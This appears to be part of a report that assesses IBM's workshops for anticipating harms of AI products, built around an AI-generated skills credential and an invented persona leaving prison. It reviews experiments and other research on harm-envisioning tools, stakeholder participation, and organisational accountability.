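It is also unclear whether anyone like the personas took part. Tyszko and Boinodiris stress that the work needed diverse people with a wide range of lived experience, but they do not say whether any participants had been in prison or driven for a ride-share company. The organisers had set a higher standard when they invited developers to join. Education Design Lab and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Experience You Project Paper* states that design "should include participation from all stakeholder groups", including users, and that each team was expected to report how it had assessed bias. edWeb's *Redefining Workforce Technology* describes an earlier effort, also with the Foundation's network, in which frontline workers did help to write design principles for the same kind of record.

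Later publications add little about harms. The Foundation released a longer report, *Empowered by Experience*, in October 2023. Its summary states that eight teams from 20 organisations showed AI could produce the records at scale, and mentions neither IBM's sessions nor any harm (U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 2023). A second report, *Transforming Experience into Opportunity*, followed in June 2026, after field tests with nine partner organisations. The Foundation's summary of that report treats how to expand as the remaining question (U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 2026).

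The workshops may have left one trace in the project. The project paper had three example users: a single parent working in supply chains, a laid-off electrical engineer and a navy veteran. None was in prison. But *Navigating the Future of Work*, a co-author's summary of the 2023 report in Micro-credential Multiverse, describes the unemployed persona, now called Antoine, as incarcerated in one passage. IBM's fourth persona may have been carried into the project. However, the summary presents stigma as something the credentials help people like Antoine overcome, and does not consider that a credential might add to it.

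### One persona through all three exercises

This invented example, which is not from the Foundation's project, shows how a credential could add to the stigma. The persona, Ray, is 41, earned a welding certificate in a state prison and will leave in four months.

In layers of effect, the group writes the primary effect in the middle: the AI reads Ray's certificate and a letter from his instructor, and produces a credential that lists his skills. The secondary effect is that the company behind the service charges employers to search the credentials. Then the group adds tertiary effects:

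- The credential names the prison, and an employer screens Ray out.
- An employer who likes to hire people leaving prison finds Ray because the credential names the prison.
- The AI notices in the letter that Ray taught newer welders, so he applies for a better job than he had planned to.
- Ray has no internet access in prison and can't check the credential for mistakes.

In dichotomy mapping, the group puts the note about teaching under benefits and the one about internet access under harms. The first two notes describe opposite results of the same fact, so the place of issue goes in both columns. This matters for the remedy, because if the service permanently deleted the prison's name from every credential, Ray would lose the employer who wanted to hire him. Someone who uses Zhou's distinction between individuals and society might add that employers could learn which courses run mainly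 in prisons and start to give less weight to those certificates, whoever holds them.

In the ethical hacking exercise, the group picks fairness from the Foundation's four principles and concludes that Ray has a right to decide who learns where he trained. One participant objects that an employer has a fair claim to know. The others reply that the credential exists to show whether Ray can weld, and that an employer who must run a background check can do so separately. The group then designs a protection that lets Ray review the credential and remove the place of issue before the service issues it.

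The project paper already included a promise that people could confirm the AI-generated skills and choose which to disclose, so a workshop that stopped at a review screen would have added very little. The group should now try to defeat its own protection, which is easy in this case. The AI may have copied the prison's name from the instructor's letter into a skill description, so Ray has to be able to remove it everywhere. The organisation that issues a credential also signs it digitally, and an employer who checks the signature would see the prison's name. A college or state agency that oversees the course could sign it instead.

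Leaving out the place of issue might itself reveal that Ray trained in prison. If only people who trained there remove it, employers will soon learn what a missing place means. The service should leave it out of everyone's credential unless the holder chooses to add it. Ray can still show it to the employer who recruits former prisoners, and other employers can't infer anything from its absence.

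The remaining note is about internet access. Ray can't use a review screen while he is in prison, and if prison staff approve the credential for him, they are exercising his right. The service should keep the credential from employers until Ray has approved it himself, on paper if necessary.

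## How well the workshops find harms and change what gets built

Ray's group, which is invented, thought of every harm it needed to, but a real group may miss some. There appears to be no controlled test of how often groups miss harms when they use layers of effect or dichotomy mapping. Researchers have tested other ways of getting people to anticipate harms, and some are similar enough to IBM's exercises to be informative.

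Boinodiris has described clients having "epiphanies" in her sessions, but a client can have an epiphany and still build the same product. In an experiment at Google, people reported that a method had changed their thinking, even though it did not help them find more harms.

### Whether such exercises help people foresee harms

The tool Farsight shows developers AI-generated examples of how people might use a product and whom it might hurt. In *Farsight* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested it on 42 people who write prompts for language models. Each participant first had ten minutes to list, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then practised on a classifier for toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's Harm Modeling instructions with a list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms for an article summariser,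 again without help.

On average, people who had practised with Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than in their first attempt, and users of the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Users of the written guide listed slightly fewer, although many said it had changed their approach and several described its list of harms as a mental checklist. Recordings of the sessions partly support this, since after using the guide more of them started from how people would use the product instead of how it might malfunction. An epiphany reported by the consultant who ran the session is weaker evidence than these results, because nobody has counted anything.

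A later experiment is closer to Boinodiris's argument, because the participants looked for harms in a plan, before anyone had built the system, and most of them were not engineers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, formed six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer planned three AI systems, using scenarios adapted from real incidents with the names removed. The product manager and the designer then searched the plans for choices that could lead to harm, with different help for each plan:

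| Help for the reviewers | Average number of problems found | Median likelihood of the harms (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A shared document with Harm Modeling | 1.9 | 2 |
| A checklist for each stage of development | 3.7 | 3 |
| The checklists and AI-generated personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

The two researchers who rated the harms did not know which kind of help had produced them. They judged the harms found with the checklists more likely than those found with the document, but no more severe. People found extra problems when they used personas, which is encouraging for IBM's method because it also uses them.

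However, only 12 people searched the plans for problems, working separately for about 15 minutes on each plan. The experiment therefore can't show what a group would gain by talking, which is the main reason for holding a workshop. Wu and colleagues counted and rated the problems the reviewers found. Because the scenarios came from real incidents, the researchers could have run a stricter test by checking how often a reviewer predicted what had actually gone wrong.

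Stories also seem to help people find harms. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of health products. One group started straight away, another first read short AI-generated stories in which a product helped or hurt someone, and a third also discussed such stories with simulated experts.

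The researchers sorted the harms into 17 kinds. In the group without stories, three kinds (worse health or well-being, loss of a service, and violations of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. To measure how widely each group's answers spread, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to kind i. H is zero if everyone names the same kind of harm, and about 4.09 if the answers fall evenly across all 17 kinds. The groups scored 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to the power of H shows that this variety is equivalent to answers spread evenly across about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm, respectively.

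Some kinds of harm, including cultural harms and violence made easier by technology, came up only in the discussion group. But a far-fetched answer can raise the score as much as a perceptive one, so the result shows that people thought more widely, not that they predicted harms better. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the study measured only their immediate responses.

Many developers would rather not do responsible AI (RAI) work. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited such people for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. The 29 participants looked for harms in their own projects, first unaided and then with AI-generated stories about those projects. Some received plain stories, while others received stories meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of these, a maintenance system neglects an accessibility lift because only one employee uses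 it, and the lift eventually breaks down with him inside.

With the surprising stories, people added an average of 1.4 categories of harm they had not named before, compared with 0.3 for the plain stories. They also spent twice as long on the task. One participant, who worked on code generation, recorded no harms at first and considered societal harm irrelevant to the field. After reading the stories, this participant conceded that a model could be biased against code written by people who don't work in English. Everyone did the unaided task first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of story.

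The few participants who were already enthusiastic about responsible AI gained little from the stories. A company that volunteers for an ethics workshop may send the people who need it least. For less enthusiastic participants, it would help if the facilitator brought a specific, unexpected story about the product under discussion. The general guides ranked last in both experiments that included one.

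### Who speaks for the people affected

A team can't check its assumptions against a persona it invented. Participants who have spent an afternoon on Ray may feel that they understand people leaving prison, though none of them has asked one. Consulting such people may not be enough either. Sloane and colleagues argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that consultation changes little if the people consulted have no power over the result.

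Wu and colleagues call their own personas a starting point and not a substitute for real stakeholders. They warn that a language model may repeat common assumptions and is unlikely to reveal problems that people know from experience. One designer in the study worried that, without further research, they couldn't tell which of the suggested harms were true or which mattered most. Personas that a workshop group writes itself have the same weakness, because the group can draw only on what it already believes.

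Research on these methods has a similar gap. In the Farsight experiment, seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, rated how likely and how severe each harm was. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, averaging 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters should ideally have included people likely to suffer the harms.

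The participants disagreed about what counts as a harm. When the tool suggested that students who don't use a mathematics tutor might feel left behind, some thought this was crucial, while others saw no reason to consider people who don't use the product. A workshop group will have the same argument, and if everyone present works for the company, the group will usually adopt the company's view of harm.

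Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, include lay people in their method because they argue that experts have biases of their own and may narrow the range of harms under discussion, while lay people may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. Tantalaki and colleagues are particularly concerned about "passive" stakeholders, people whom a system affects substantially but who take no part in building or running it. An employee whose messages a model scores is one example. Their case for including lay people is an argument, not a result of testing the method.

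Boinodiris's answer is to bring outsiders into the workshops. This only answers the complaint about imagining people if some of the outsiders belong to the group being imagined. A philosopher or a parent may ask good questions about Ray's credential but know no more about leaving prison than the engineers do.

Even the right people may not speak freely. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 workshops that they developed and ran at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. In these "moral imagination" workshops, a team role-plays users, regulators and others in a story about its product's future, then discusses what is at stake and commits to particular actions.

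In one workshop, a senior manager took over the conversation early and justified decisions the team had already made. He also posted his views in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be thinking alone. The junior staff said very little until the facilitators collected written answers before the next discussion and invited junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging the manager. In other sessions, calling on quiet people produced only reluctant, minimal answers. A visitor from outside the company will probably need more help to contradict a manager than these engineers did.

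*Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* suggests interviewing real users instead, as the guide's imaginary hotel team did. Unlike a persona, a guest can say something that nobody on the team expected. But the team decides whom to interview and what to ask, which is how the hotel's staff were left out.

Both remedies improve what the team knows, but neither gives the affected people power over the decision. The company that wanted to score its employees' communication skills could give them that power by letting staff representatives veto the use of those scores in promotions. A weaker version would require the project's owner to answer each of the representatives' objections in writing.

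Evidence on whether participation of any kind changes AI systems may come from Katie Shilton's group at the University of Maryland. *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026), an announcement from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, says the group searched academic literature and YouTube for cases from around the world, looking at who participated and what the outcome was. The announcement gives no findings. Shilton values participation, it says, because developers can control whether AI is trustworthy, even though nobody can control whether people trust it.

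### Whether anyone acts on the findings

A workshop is most useful to a team that has not noticed a harm, but sometimes the team already has. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) describes research by Widder and colleagues on software engineers who could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without any checklist or set of principles, but lacked the power to act on them. Some stayed quiet because they could not afford to lose the job, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or needed to stay employed to keep a visa. An engineer in that position would also stay quiet about any other harm a workshop helped them find.

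Ruster's paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, reviews the literature on why responsible AI so often fails in practice. It identifies four barriers:

- Developers believe that technology is neutral.
- People who see a problem lack the power to act.
- Organisations divide the work so finely that nobody understands the whole system.
- The organisation's culture doesn't support responsible behaviour.

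Ruster describes a mismatch between these barriers and the usual technical remedies, such as software that looks for bias in data. The remedies adjust a model or the process of building it, but the barriers also involve an organisation's purpose, rules and incentives. Ruster recommends using sociotechnical approaches alongside the technical ones.

Ruster recommends design practices, among other approaches, so the criticism does not count against Boinodiris's workshops. Ruster credits design practices with partly addressing two of the barriers, the belief in neutrality and the lack of power. They plausibly weaken the belief in neutrality, since it is hard to keep thinking of a product as neutral after covering a wall with notes about its effects. It is harder to accept that they address the lack of power, because a workshop may give an engineer better arguments and a few allies but doesn't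 change who decides about their job or their visa. Ruster also quotes a 2021 judgment by Morley and colleagues that there was little evidence that tools for putting AI ethics into practice made AI systems more governable.

Wong, Madaio and Merrill made a related criticism of AI ethics toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, the toolkits contain unstated assumptions about who does the ethical work and how a concern leads to action. They may therefore leave open who is responsible for a problem and who has the power to insist on a solution. IBM's three exercises also leave responsibility open, because no step assigns an owner or a deadline to a protection.

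Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training on responsible AI. The data scientists largely ignored the templates. One developer said she would use them only if the organisation made her, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

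Boinodiris says that when she asks organisations who is accountable for their AI, she hears three replies: "we don't use AI", "no one" and "everyone". The first may only mean that nobody has checked whether the organisation's suppliers have put AI into their software. "Everyone" can have much the same result as "no one" if each person expects somebody else to act. Lange and colleagues saw this in their workshops, where some participants accepted that an issue was real but called it a policy decision or a matter for the legal department.

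Boinodiris wants organisations to name accountable people and give them funding and the power to shut a project down. This is her best reply to the critics because it addresses the lack of power that Ruster describes. But it is a demand on the organisation rather than a feature of the workshop. A company could appoint such people without holding a design thinking session. If it only holds the sessions, it may end up with just a list of harms.

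The Google workshops suggest a smaller step that any team could take, which is to write specific commitments into its goals or product requirements. When teams did this, the commitments kept coming up in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards. Ray's group would therefore enter "leave out the place of issue by default" in the product requirements, with an engineer's name beside it, before the workshop ended.

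The evidence for this pattern is limited. Lange and colleagues did not formally evaluate outcomes or follow up systematically. The teams had also volunteered, and those that already meant to act may have been the most willing to write down their commitments. Teams close to a launch tended to postpone the discussion, just when they most needed it. Starting early, as Boinodiris prefers, would help with this.

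Two months after the sessions, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants to find out whether the stories had affected their work, and nine replied. The six who had read surprising stories described practical changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. Of the three who had read plain stories, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing, and one had plans but had not yet acted on them. These answers are encouraging, but they come from very few people, and participants who had done something were probably more likely to reply.

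To turn concerns into decisions, IBM has a central ethics board, "focal points" in its business units who act as local contacts for ethical questions, and a 2021 playbook called Ethics by Design. In principle, this supplies much of what the three exercises lack, because teams know whom to approach and difficult cases can reach people senior enough to refuse them. Whether it works depends on how often those people refuse. The most useful evidence would be a record of projects the board changed or stopped, including any where stopping meant losing a sale.

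IBM also sells responsible AI services, and most accounts of their success come from the company or its clients. Boinodiris, for example, described the credentials project together with the client. Clients have little reason to announce that they nearly built something harmful, so a successful workshop might never be reported publicly. An organisation that runs a workshop can still collect its own evidence by keeping the list of harms and protections, noting which protections the engineers built, and, a year after launch, comparing the list with the complaints it has received.
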